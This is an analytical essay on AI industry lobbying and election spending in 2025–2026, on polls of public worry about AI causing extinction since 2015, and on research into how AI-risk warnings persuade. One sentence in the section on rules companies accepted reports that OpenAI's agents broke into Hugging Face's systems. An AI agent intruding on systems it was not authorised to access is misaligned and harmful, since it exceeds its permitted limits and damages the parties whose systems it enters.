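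Anthropic had less success the following summer. It nearly tripled its federal lobbying spending to $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, but in June the government used export controls to halt its Fable model over fears about hacking. Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026) lists the release of new models among the main subjects that companies lobbied on. Some of the record spending may therefore have been a reaction to losing, which makes it a poor measure of influence.

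### The midterms

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they stay formally independent of candidates. The network's donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) explains that Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that had built up a huge fund and used it to punish candidates who wanted to regulate crypto. If this works, the group only has to attack a few people to deter the rest.

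Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress, who had co-written the state's RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed required AI companies with more than $100 million in revenue to publish security protocols, disclose serious incidents, and make sure their models didn't create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in losses, according to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*.

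Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* recounts that, shortly after the advertisements against Bores began, Governor Kathy Hochul was reported to be considering weakening the bill. She signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53 and cut the fines. The timing looks suspicious. The $100 million behind the campaign might have worried Hochul, but the advertisements themselves can't have worried her much, because the network had spent only $118,350 against Bores in that first week, in one congressional district.

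Bores lost his primary in June 2026. Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against him, while Public First, a rival network that wants stricter rules, spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a clear victory for the companies that opposed the RAISE Act.

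A lot of the money for stricter rules also came from an AI company. Anthropic gave about half of the $80 million that Public First's nonprofit had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, though Sledge notes that Anthropic barred the use of its donations in elections. By the end of the midterms, Public First had spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. These figures undermine a claim by Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, quoted in Infobae, that all the money was on the side of no regulation.

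In NDTV Profit's tally of the November elections, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future had won, with two races uncalled. Of the 17 candidates Public First backed, 10 won. We can learn very little from the comparison, because Leading the Future put much of its money into safe seats. Sledge found that the two networks had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. In the primaries, they had spent a little over $21 million of their $50.7 million on Bores alone.

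Super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, in the general election. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline," even though Trump had won the state by 18 points. Public First also had losses among Republicans. Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group, spent over $1 million opposing the Democrat Jimmy Gomez and the Republican Aaron Flint, both of whom lost, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

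Republicans generally had a terrible year in 2026, so the election results are weak evidence that voters defeated AI money. The Straits Times' *US midterms* cites the cost of living, the war in Iran, and American voters' habit of punishing the president's party in midterms. Musk spent more than $445 million and also lost his biggest races. Voters did dislike data centres, rejecting them in 40 of 41 ballot measures by Stan's count.

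The advertisements can't have taught voters much about AI. The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* found that they usually avoided the donors' main issue. Leading the Future's first advertisement for Chris Gober in Texas called him a Trump conservative and, on technology, mentioned only "American technology investment".

The donors may have been buying a friendly hearing afterwards. NDTV Profit points out that access to a few legislators is more useful for blocking a law than for passing one. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than pro-AI spending. Some of the politicians the donors backed are already unreliable. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI regulations that its funders oppose.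 In October Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working, and Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested.

### Rules that companies accepted

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI, despite the lobbying and with some support from companies. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote California's and Colorado's best-known AI legislation, are about to join the House of Representatives. These laws, and the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against stopping such laws, would be hard to explain if access let companies write the rules.

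The laws that passed mostly require disclosure, though. Companies must publish their plans and report what goes wrong. This is a modest burden for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which were publishing safety plans before any state required them. The harder requirements in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, which could have forced a company to withhold or shut down a dangerous model, did not become law. The companies failed to prevent regulation, but they had much more success arguing for less strict rules.

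In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation, which went further than the "light-touch" federal policy that its president's super PAC was paying to promote. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, so the company needed to look responsible. The call also fits OpenAI's long-standing preference for federal rules over state ones, because these could easily override state laws. A national law could be stricter or weaker than the state laws, depending on what Congress puts in it.

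On 29 September, the White House produced a much weaker, voluntary accord with executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta. Under it, the companies would regulate themselves through internal controls, board supervision and outside audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The audits might turn out to be useful, but a moral obligation can't be enforced in court.

Infobae notes that the accord came in the companies' most expensive quarter of lobbying so far. It left them in charge of their own safety. OpenAI had asked for mandatory rules that same month but accepted voluntary ones. This outcome fits two explanations. OpenAI may have wanted mandatory rules and failed to get them from a president who disliked regulation, or it may have felt free to ask because it expected Congress to do nothing. The government hadn't given up on enforcement entirely, since the Federal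 Trade Commission sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil demands for information about safety incidents and privacy.

### Money, access and arriving first

The companies had far more access than campaigners between 2023 and 2026, and they spent record sums to keep it. In several cases they got at least part of what they wanted. This does not establish that they got it because they reached officials first. A company with 20 lobbyists and a product that the government wants to buy would have influence even if campaigners had met with every official a decade earlier.

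Transformer argues that the AI safety community left a vacuum by working in private, and that lobbyists have been filling it. The dates only partly fit this argument. Some companies had long-standing general contacts with officials, but OpenAI and Anthropic registered to lobby in 2023, and Leading the Future didn't exist until 2025. If arriving early were decisive, Google and Microsoft should have secured pre-emption long ago. Nvidia hardly lobbied before 2025 and then won one of the largest concessions of the period, so money, or Trump's wish to sell chips, apparently made up for its late start.

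The American states offer a better test than Washington because many of them have considered similar bills. State lobbying registers could show when companies first lobbied each legislature on AI, and campaigners could supply the dates of their own first meetings. Researchers could then compare states with similar lobbying spending and politics to see whether bills did worse where companies had lobbied before campaigners did. If the order made no difference but spending did, spending would better explain the results.

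Companies probably send lobbyists early to the states where they expect trouble, which would distort the comparison. A campaign group could avoid this by briefing a randomly chosen half of a legislature's new members in their first weeks, before company lobbyists reached them, and giving the other half the same briefing a few months later. Both halves would face the same companies with the same budgets, so a lasting difference in how they voted would have to come from the timing.

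## How has public belief about extinction risk changed since 2015?

In spring 2015, Monmouth University telephoned 1,005 Americans and asked how worried they were that AI might someday "pose a threat to the existence of the human race". Forty-four per cent were worried, 16 per cent very and 28 per cent somewhat. Monmouth asked 805 people the same question in late January 2023, and 55 per cent were worried.

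Few pollsters have repeated a question about AI over so many years. Our World in Data, which charts public attitudes to AI, says that long-run, comparable data on the subject is rare. Most of the percentages in the news come from questions that a pollster asked only once, and the differences between them often have more to do with the questions than with public opinion.

### Was the rise real?

Some of Monmouth's 11-point increase could be luck, because each poll reached only a sample of the country. The standard error is the typical size of the mistake that sampling causes. For a share *p* among *n* people, it is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. To get the standard error of a difference between two separate polls, we add the two quantities under the square root:

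√(0.44 × 0.56 / 1,005 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 805) ≈ 0.0235

That is about 2.4 percentage points. The increase is more than four and a half times as large, and an increase that large would almost never occur by chance.

But this calculation treats both polls as simple random samples. Monmouth weighted its answers to make the sample resemble the population, which makes the estimates less precise. Its margin of error for 2023, plus or minus 5.7 points, is about 1.65 times what the simple formula gives. Worry almost certainly rose, but if weighting affected the 2015 poll as much, the standard error of the difference is nearer 3.9 points, and the true increase could be from about 3 to 19 points.

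The open letters of 2023 can't explain the increase, because the pause letter came out almost two months after Monmouth finished its interviews, and the extinction statement two months after that. ChatGPT is a more plausible explanation, since 60 per cent of the 2023 respondents had heard of it or something like it, but the increase could have happened at any time in the eight years between the polls. Hawking and Musk had also given their warnings only months before the 2015 poll, so those warnings may already have affected its result.

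Americans grew more worried about AI's threat to human existence between 2015 and 2023, but not more negative about AI in general. The share expecting it to do more harm than good was 42 per cent in 2015 and 41 per cent in 2023, and the share expecting it to hurt jobs and the economy went from 72 to 73 per cent.

Greater awareness of AI doesn't fully explain the rise in worry either. Between 2015 and 2023, the share of people who had heard a lot about recent developments rose from 12 to 35 per cent, and the share who had heard nothing fell from 35 to 13 per cent. But in 2015 these groups were about equally worried: 44 per cent of those who had heard a lot, 42 per cent of those who had heard a little, and 47 per cent of those who had heard nothing. If people had only moved between groups, about 43 per cent would have been worried in 2023, so people must have become more worried whether or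 not they followed the subject.

### A fall and a recovery

The polling firm YouGov has the best series for the years since then. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) gives the results from 20,810 American adults on 3 April 2023, twelve days after the date on the pause letter. YouGov asked how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and has repeated the question regularly since.

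| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| April 2026 | 45% |

Public concern about extinction risk in April 2026 was about where it had been three years earlier, after a substantial dip. *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* (Nanji) reports the low point, from a survey of 1,110 adults, and it is too far below the first reading to be explained by sampling error. The recovery is probably real too. YouGov (2025) found a six-point rise between March and June 2025, and YouGov (2026) has the latest figure for all adults, with a margin of error of 3.8 points.

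YouGov has no reading from before the pause letter, so 46 per cent may already have been a temporary peak. That would fit the recollection that everyone in AI talked about extinction for a while and then moved on. If so, the most successful publicity the subject had ever had raised concern for a year or so at most. But this is only a guess about the cause, because ChatGPT was also new in April 2023 and people might have calmed down as they got used to it.

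Liberals and conservatives have moved further apart since 2023, when 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61 and 44 per cent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Researchers who avoided public outreach in 2017 had feared that it would polarise the issue. Something like that has happened, though only liberals' views have changed much. A Republican president who dislikes AI regulation may have as much to do with this as anything campaigners did.

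YouGov has asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. Five per cent chose robots or AI in 2016, 7 per cent in February 2022 and 17 per cent in 2023, shortly after the extinction statement, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023). No other cause gained in the 15 months after February 2022. ChatGPT's release and the warnings both came in that period, so the poll can't separate their effects. AI was still far behind nuclear war (55 per cent), climate change (38 per cent) and pandemics (29 per cent), and Britons were no more likely than a year earlier to expect an extinction event in their lifetime.

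The share of Britons who wanted the government to make realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI rose from 27 per cent in 2016 to 64 per cent, about the same as the share who wanted plans for meteorites.

### How much depends on the question

In 2017, half of Americans agreed in a Morning Consult poll that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation with links to effective altruism, asked Americans to choose the most likely cause of extinction from a list, and an estimated 4 per cent chose AI. The polls asked different questions, so the lower figure does not show that the fear had collapsed. Agreeing with an alarming statement presented alone is easier than choosing AI over nuclear war.

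Polls that ask for a probability of extinction also produce very different answers. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list updated until 2024, includes two such polls from the first half of 2023. Public First asked about the risk of AI causing extinction within a hundred years and offered six options. The median answer was 1 per cent. Less than three months later, Rethink Priorities asked for the probability of extinction by 2100 and got a median of 15 per cent. The 22-word extinction statement came out between the two polls, but it is unlikely to have raised the public's estimate fifteenfold.

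The time frame in a survey question also affects the answers. In April 2023, 44 per cent of Americans told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, in response to a question with no time limit. Rethink Priorities estimated that month that 9 per cent thought this at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22 per cent within 50. A person who expects AI to end humanity eventually, perhaps in a thousand years, could truthfully tell YouGov that extinction is likely and tell Rethink Priorities that it is unlikely within 50 years.

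More people agree with a weaker claim. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023, 61 per cent of respondents believed that AI's uncontrollable effects could be harmful enough to "risk humankind's future". People can agree with that without expecting anyone to die, because the future could go badly in other ways.

The answer options also affect the totals. Monmouth's interviewers didn't offer "don't know" as an option, and almost nobody volunteered it, whereas 13 per cent of YouGov's respondents in April 2023 were unsure. Without them, YouGov's 46 per cent becomes about 53 per cent, close to Monmouth's January figure. The two pollsters' results differ much more by age. Monmouth found that 46 per cent of adults under 35 were worried, compared with 61 per cent of those aged 55 and over. In YouGov's second poll that April, 60 per cent of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with only 30 per cent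 of those aged 65 and over. Monmouth polled by telephone and YouGov used an online panel of volunteers, and at least one of them must have misrepresented the views of the young or the old.

Some changes to the wording made no difference to the share of people who were concerned. After critics objected that the first April 2023 poll had led people towards a worried answer, YouGov ran the second poll with different questions beforehand and allowed respondents to say that AI could not possibly end humanity. Ten per cent chose that answer, but the total concerned was again 46 per cent.

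In that second poll, YouGov first asked how concerned people were about the human race ending, without mentioning a cause, and 43 per cent were at least somewhat concerned. More people were concerned about AI ending humanity, which is inconsistent, because anyone worried about that should also be worried about humanity ending. YouGov's explanation is that naming a cause makes people more likely to say they are concerned. In a more recent survey, which YouGov had published by March 2026, 41 per cent were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, four points fewer than said so about AI a few weeks later. That gap is small enough to be chance, but it is in the same direction.

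Android Central (2025) headlined its report on a Yahoo/YouGov poll of 1,770 adults with the claim that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. In the same poll, 61 per cent thought it likely that "AI will continue to improve, but it will never surpass human intelligence". Yet about five months later, 54 per cent told YouGov that AI already was more intelligent than people or was likely to become so. It's unlikely that many people had changed their minds. Respondents probably had no firm opinion and found both statements plausible.

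Some pollsters don't ask about extinction, so negative answers in their surveys shouldn't be counted as fear of it. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 Americans about AI's effect on the country over ten years. It found that 42 per cent expected the effect to be negative and 17 per cent expected it to be positive.

### The September 2026 polls

The alarms of September 2026 prompted several new polls, with higher numbers. Public First surveyed 2,064 Americans for Politico from 13 to 15 September, just after Amodei's essay. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* added these three figures together. Even a moderate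 risk of extinction is reason for fear, but people without a strong view would also choose that answer. Only 7 per cent saw no risk, according to the Russian news agency Interfax (2026). The political gap was smaller than in YouGov's figures, with 61 per cent on the right and about 70 per cent on the left seeing at least a moderate risk.

On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That is 28 points higher than YouGov's 45 per cent in April, but "could potentially threaten" is a much weaker claim than "will cause the end". The warnings may well have frightened some people, but only a repeat of the April question could show how much of the difference is due to the wording.

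Quinnipiac did repeat a broader question, whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reported that 55 per cent thought so in March 2026, up 11 points in a year. In September, 53 per cent did. So the alarms didn't make people more pessimistic about AI's effect on their daily lives, though fear of extinction could have risen separately, as it had between Monmouth's two polls.

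Many of these people may be thinking of humans misusing AI rather than a superintelligence that nobody can control. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll of 2,051 adults, found the same order, though most were worried about both. A respondent who imagines a dictator with AI weapons could give the same answer about human survival as one who agrees with Yudkowsky.

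Opinions about slowing down AI also vary with the wording of the question. Very few people in the CBS poll wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. But in the Politico poll 48 per cent wanted to pause development of more advanced models, and 30 per cent told Quinnipiac that companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

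### Believing it and giving it weight

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June. Twenty-seven per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, while 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but didn't name AI as one of their top two issues.

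By subtraction, about 2 per cent of voters both thought extinction likely and gave AI priority. So roughly 7 per cent of those who thought extinction likely gave AI priority, compared with 5 or 6 per cent of everyone else. Because the figures are rounded, the true gap might be slightly larger or zero. Expecting AI to kill everyone seems to have hardly any effect on whether voters treat AI as a priority.

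The headline's claim that these voters "don't care" goes too far. Someone who can name only two issues may choose prices and health care but still care about AI, or may think politicians can't do anything about AI. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for people until it affects their own lives, after which opinion can change quickly. He compares it to abortion, where polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans.

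Rethink Priorities had found much the same thing three years earlier. It thought YouGov's word "concerned" was ambiguous, because people might mean that extinction was probable, that it would be terrible, or that they were anxious about it. So it asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, and an estimated 72 per cent worried little or not at all. It asked again in early June 2023, days after the extinction statement. The share worrying at least a fair amount had risen by only about three points, close to what chance could produce. People who expected more harm than good from AI were more likely to worry than people who expected extinction, perhaps because losing a job is easier to imagine.

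People are generally more worried about other effects of AI than about extinction. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 18 per cent were very concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 45 per cent about AI replacing jobs and 63 per cent about misleading deepfakes. But 57 per cent were very concerned about a decline of human oversight in decision-making, which is much closer to what people who fear superintelligence describe. In Britain in 2023, 17 per cent thought first of the apocalypse when they thought about AI, while 52 per cent thought of everyday matters such as jobs.

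Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) tracks general attitudes to AI but does not cover beliefs about extinction. The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, and was 52 per cent again in June 2026. But among adults under 30 it has continued to rise, from 42 per cent in 2023 to 55 per cent. The share of all adults who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs has also risen over the past two years, from 64 to 71 per cent. In Gallup's surveys, trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose until 2025 and then slipped.

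### Were people hearing it for the first time?

Monmouth's first poll, in 2015, is hard to reconcile with Alfour's claim that people are only now hearing of the danger. In that poll, 44 per cent of Americans were worried that artificial intelligence might threaten human existence, though 30 per cent hadn't heard the term. They can't have got this idea from newspapers alone, given how rarely the New York Times mentioned losing control of AI. Films are the obvious source, but none of the pollsters asked people where they had got the idea.

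Monmouth explained what AI was and a few questions later asked about a threat to the human race, so some respondents who had never considered the possibility may have become worried during the phone call. YouGov's finding that naming a cause raises concern suggests this happens. When Britons had to pick the most likely causes of extinction from a list in 2016, only 5 per cent included AI. Many people evidently found the danger plausible when somebody mentioned it, but few gave it much thought otherwise.

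A person can be afraid of killer robots without knowing that some of the world's leading computer scientists take extinction seriously, or why they do. The 2023 statement was meant to tell people about these scientists' concern, but none of these polls measured whether people had known about it beforehand. Rethink Priorities came closest, though it asked what respondents thought the public believed, not what scientists believed. On average, respondents guessed that 18 per cent of Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, double the actual figure.

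In 2015, 28 per cent of college graduates were worried about AI threatening human existence, compared with 54 per cent of people with a high school education or less. Legislators and senior journalists are mostly graduates, so they may also have been less worried than the general public, but a national poll includes too few of them to check.

The polls are weaker evidence of what an early campaign would have achieved. Between April 2023 and December 2024, concern about AI ending humanity fell by ten points, even though famous people had signed public warnings. The effect of a burst of warnings in 2016 could have faded just as quickly. A campaign that continued for years might have had a more lasting effect, but nobody ran one, so the polls can't show whether it would have.

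## Does it matter which message people hear first?

Experiments on political arguments suggest that most people lean towards whatever they heard last, because by then they have partly forgotten what came before. Alfour's complaint about a head start assumes the opposite, that people who have already heard the companies' story will resist a later warning.

The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman published two experiments on message order in 2010. They gave people arguments for and against a policy, such as the Patriot Act, the security law passed after the attacks of September 2001. When people read both sides in one sitting, the arguments roughly cancelled out. When days or weeks separated the two sides, most people ended up closer to the side they had read last.

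Some people gave more weight to the first argument instead. They had made up their minds while reading it, and they remembered their verdict even if they forgot the details. Chong and Druckman produced this effect deliberately by asking some participants how much each statement raised or lowered their support for the law, which pushed them to reach a verdict. They asked others only how dynamic the wording was, and those people were easier to persuade later.

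Chong and Druckman, in *Counter-Framing Effects*, ran another experiment over time to find the best way to answer an opponent's frame, the aspect of an issue that a message emphasizes. They found that this depends on the audience. People who are motivated to form strong opinions when they first meet an issue tend to defend those opinions against later replies, at least under some conditions.

Voters and legislators may therefore respond differently to a late warning. Most voters give AI little thought, so a reassuring interview from 2016 is unlikely to affect their views much now. Members of the 2018 Lords committee had to question witnesses, agree on conclusions and put their names to them, so if the order of messages affects anyone, it should affect people like them.

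But this doesn't always favour an early warning. Those peers heard about superintelligence and decided that the real risks were more mundane. Somebody who has considered a warning and publicly rejected it may be harder to persuade later than somebody who never heard it, though this is an inference from experiments on ordinary citizens, and nobody seems to have run similar ones on legislators. Speaking first to attentive people helps only if the argument convinces them, and the evidence for this argument was much weaker in 2018 than it is now.

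### What is left of a message after ten years?

A made-up example shows how quickly a head start can disappear. Suppose one message moves a person's opinion by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and the effect halves every four weeks. A year contains 13 of these four-week periods, so the remaining effect after a year is

10 × (1/2)¹³ ≈ 0.001 points.

If the effect halves every four weeks, it halves 130 times in ten years and is effectively zero by then. If it halves every eight weeks, about a tenth of a point remains after one year, and the effect is also effectively zero after ten.

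Real forgetting is probably less regular than this. If a tenth of the original effect never fades, the person is still one point further along after ten years, far more than the formula gives. The calculation therefore depends on the assumption that everything fades at the same rate.

Repeating a message helps, but starting years earlier may add little. Suppose a person hears the same message every four weeks, each message adds 10 points, and half the total fades before the next one. The total is 10 points after the first message, 15 after the second, 17.5 after the third and 19.8 after six months, and it never passes 20. On these assumptions, a campaigner or company that has repeated a message every month for ten years has almost no advantage over one that started six months ago, and soon loses that advantage if it stops.

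An early message has a lasting advantage only if it changes something other than a person's current mood, for example by persuading someone to take a job, found an organisation or make a public commitment. Most people who read about Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a newspaper in 2014 have presumably forgotten the article. But the book also partly motivated the founding of OpenAI, an unwelcome result for people who fear extinction. OpenAI had paid staff, a mission and a reason to keep going after the publicity ended.

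Permanent staff can also keep repeating a message. Google and Microsoft already had lobbyists in Washington when AI became a major subject there, and those lobbyists could return to the same offices every month. Few people were there to repeat the warnings of 2014 and 2015. If the companies gained something lasting from their early start, it was more likely an office and a list of contacts than influence over what the public believed.

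### Answering an argument before it arrives

An early message can prepare people to resist a later one. Psychologists call this inoculation, by analogy with a vaccine. The speaker warns people that somebody will try to change their minds, gives them a weak version of the argument, and explains what is wrong with it. When they meet the full argument, they recognise it and have an answer ready. The protection weakens as people forget, so they usually need reminders.

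Baum's advice on misinformation about superintelligence, as Yampolskiy summarises it, was to "inoculate with advance warnings", build expert consensus and avoid close association with polarising ideas. Yampolskiy also collected dozens of objections that advance warnings could have prepared people for, including that somebody can always turn the machine off and that a big company would never release a dangerous product because it would damage its reputation. He quotes Stuart Russell's list of remarks that AI researchers ought to regret, such as the argument that calculators are better than people at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world.

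A campaigner in 2016 could have told a minister that companies would call AGI too distant to worry about, and then explained why safety research might need all the time before it arrived. That sounds more useful than a general warning. But the minister would have needed reminding, and the approach would have failed if he found the companies' reassurance more convincing than the explanation, as he might well have.

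Inoculation can make people resist true arguments as well as false ones. Through its Luddite Award, ITIF told policymakers that "alarmists" would warn them of an AI apocalypse and gave them a reason to ignore the warnings. This works roughly like an inoculation, whatever ITIF intended. *Terminator* may have had a similar effect on some viewers by introducing them to the idea of hostile machines in a form that was easy to dismiss. Other viewers seem to have learned from the films that building such machines was stupid. Nobody appears to have measured which effect was larger.

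### What people do when they read about the danger

Direct tests of persuasion about AI go back to 2016, the year from which Alfour counts. That September, Scott Alexander was writing an essay on AI risk when he realised he should check whether someone had already written a better one. He asked his Slate Star Codex readers for help in *AI Persuasion Experiment* (2016).

About three thousand people took part. Alexander assigned each of them one of five essays by the last digit of their birth date. Four essays argued that AI was dangerous, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether people live in a computer simulation. He removed the authors' names from the essays. His main question, chosen beforehand, was how concerned people were about AI risk on a scale from 1 to 10. He asked only half of them this question before they read their essay, because he worried that people would anchor on their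 earlier answers.

Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reports an average rise of half a point. The four essays on AI didn't differ significantly from one another, but all beat the placebo. People also became slightly more likely to think that a superintelligence would turn hostile (from 6.4 to 6.8 on the same kind of scale) and that it would defeat humanity if it did (from 6.8 to 7.1). A month later, about two-thirds of the effect remained.

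That last figure makes the earlier example more realistic. If a third of the effect disappeared every month, less than 1 per cent would be left after a year. Alexander measured the decline over only one month, though he hoped to run another follow-up after a year, when people might have forgotten which essay they had read.

The result most relevant to Alfour's claim about unprepared audiences comes from the roughly one thousand participants who were only a little familiar with AI risk. Their concern rose by 0.8 points, which was not clearly different from the average of 0.5. If people need years of groundwork before a warning works, these participants' concern should have risen less than that of well-informed participants, but it did not. However, even this group had heard something about the subject, and the roughly 2 per cent of participants who had never come across the debate were too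 few to analyse separately.

There are good reasons not to generalise from this experiment. The participants were readers of a blog whose writer already took the danger seriously, and 70 per cent of them finished a long essay, whereas most people don't finish long essays. One commenter pointed out that participants could usually tell what response an essay was meant to produce and might have raised their scores out of politeness. Alexander replied that some readers of the placebo had seemed puzzled about its connection to AI, which suggests that they hadn't guessed its purpose. That answers part of the objection, but people who read the other four essays may still have raised their scores out of politeness.

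Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* reports a much smaller pilot study, in which short explanations raised concern about AI and support for regulation among 100 participants. He concludes that opinion is easy to influence. The sample is too small to show much about the size of the effect or which explanation works best, and he was already arguing that outreach was the most urgent cause in AI safety.

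Yampolskiy describes earlier research on how to introduce the subject to general audiences. Most approaches helped rather than backfired. The resulting advice was to let people think through the effects of human-level AI for themselves, mention credible people who had spoken about the risk, and compare AI with earlier technologies such as nuclear energy. Speakers should generally avoid science fiction, which can make the field look less serious, and shouldn't dwell on vivid disasters or talk only in abstractions such as "optimization". Speakers who follow this advice can still say that AI might kill everyone, but they have to say it rather calmly.

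### Do two warnings compete?

The idea of a head start assumes that one message keeps another from influencing public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that warnings about extinction did not displace concern about AI's present harms. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes Hoes's summary that people consistently prioritized threats such as bias, misinformation and job losses over "sci-fi doom".

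That phrase annoyed people who take extinction seriously, but it makes the result more believable. If Hoes had a bias, it was probably against the warnings, and she still found that they did no harm to the causes their critics care about. Gilardi said that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'", according to the University of Zurich.

This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who thinks campaigners came too late. People who had spent years hearing about biased software or lost jobs may still have been able to worry about extinction too. But unlike a report about biased software, a company's claim that AI will cure diseases and needs no new rules gives people a reason to reject the warning. Hoes and Gilardi compared people who had read different kinds of message, but they did not give the same people a reassurance and then a warning, so their result doesn't show whether the companies' optimism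 makes people more resistant.

### Extinction against jobs and children

Campaigners who agree about the danger differ on whether to mention extinction first. Trippenbach and colleagues think campaigners should start with harms that people can connect to their own lives. They give both psychological and political reasons.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest a psychological explanation for why the extinction statement got so much coverage but mobilised so few people. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, and a reminder can make them cling to the views they already hold. They also underestimate exponential growth, so a story in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. And they remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, which is easier for a parent imagining a child attached to a chatbot than for someone imagining a machine takeover. Trippenbach and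 colleagues cite internet search data in support. Searches about AI and suicide rose sharply after a teenager's death in 2025, and searches for AI regulation rose too, while searches for AI extinction had stayed very low apart from a small peak around the 2023 statement.

The political half of the argument is that if enough people complain about AI's effects on jobs, children and mental health, politicians may respond with testing before release, independent audits, liability and protection for whistleblowers. Those measures would also help with extinction risk. The argument is modelled on environmental policy, where separate worries about air, wildlife and energy eventually became one agenda.

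Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages, three for each of six themes, and tested them on a sample of Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which would make the person most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly.

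The jobs theme did better on average than the children theme, though the children theme did well with every wording. Extinction came last overall but ranked fourth of the six themes among respondents aged 18 to 24.

The method can't show that messages about extinction fail, because it makes people choose between messages, and one has to come last even if all 18 would have persuaded them. It also measures what people say would make them act, rather than what they do. In the focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the problem with politics, because many thought it was up to them to retrain. So even jobs, the theme that won the test, may have trouble getting people to write to a politician.

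The ranking also depends on only three messages per theme. Mental health did badly mainly because of one message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average would have been neutral. A better message about extinction might have raised that theme's average too, though it would have needed a larger increase to reach neutral.

The psychological explanation fits the results imperfectly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about extinction, although both remind people of death. Much of the concern about children and chatbots also comes from stories of suicide. If people reject messages mainly because they can't bear to think about death, messages on both subjects should have done badly too. Familiarity explains the results better, since most people have seen pictures of Hiroshima, and most know a teenager. Trippenbach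 and colleagues admit that they have no direct experimental evidence for any of the three mechanisms in the case of AI.

Trippenbach and colleagues also acknowledge the political risks. Public anger about chatbots could end with age limits and parental controls that do nothing about superintelligence. It could also provoke the companies into a counter-campaign that dismisses the concerns as a moral panic. Trippenbach and colleagues think their strategy can work if campaigners deliberately connect each harm to wider regulation, but the message test shows only which opening sentence people prefer, not whether people drawn in by that sentence will stay interested when campaigners turn to wider regulation.

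A larger British trial supports part of their case. In March 2026, the Social Change Lab reported a randomised experiment with 3,467 adults, whose plans it had registered in advance. People read about a harm from AI, and the researchers measured how willing they were to act on it. On the resulting index, which doesn't show percentages of people, environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The researchers presumably set the top theme at 100 and scaled the others to match.

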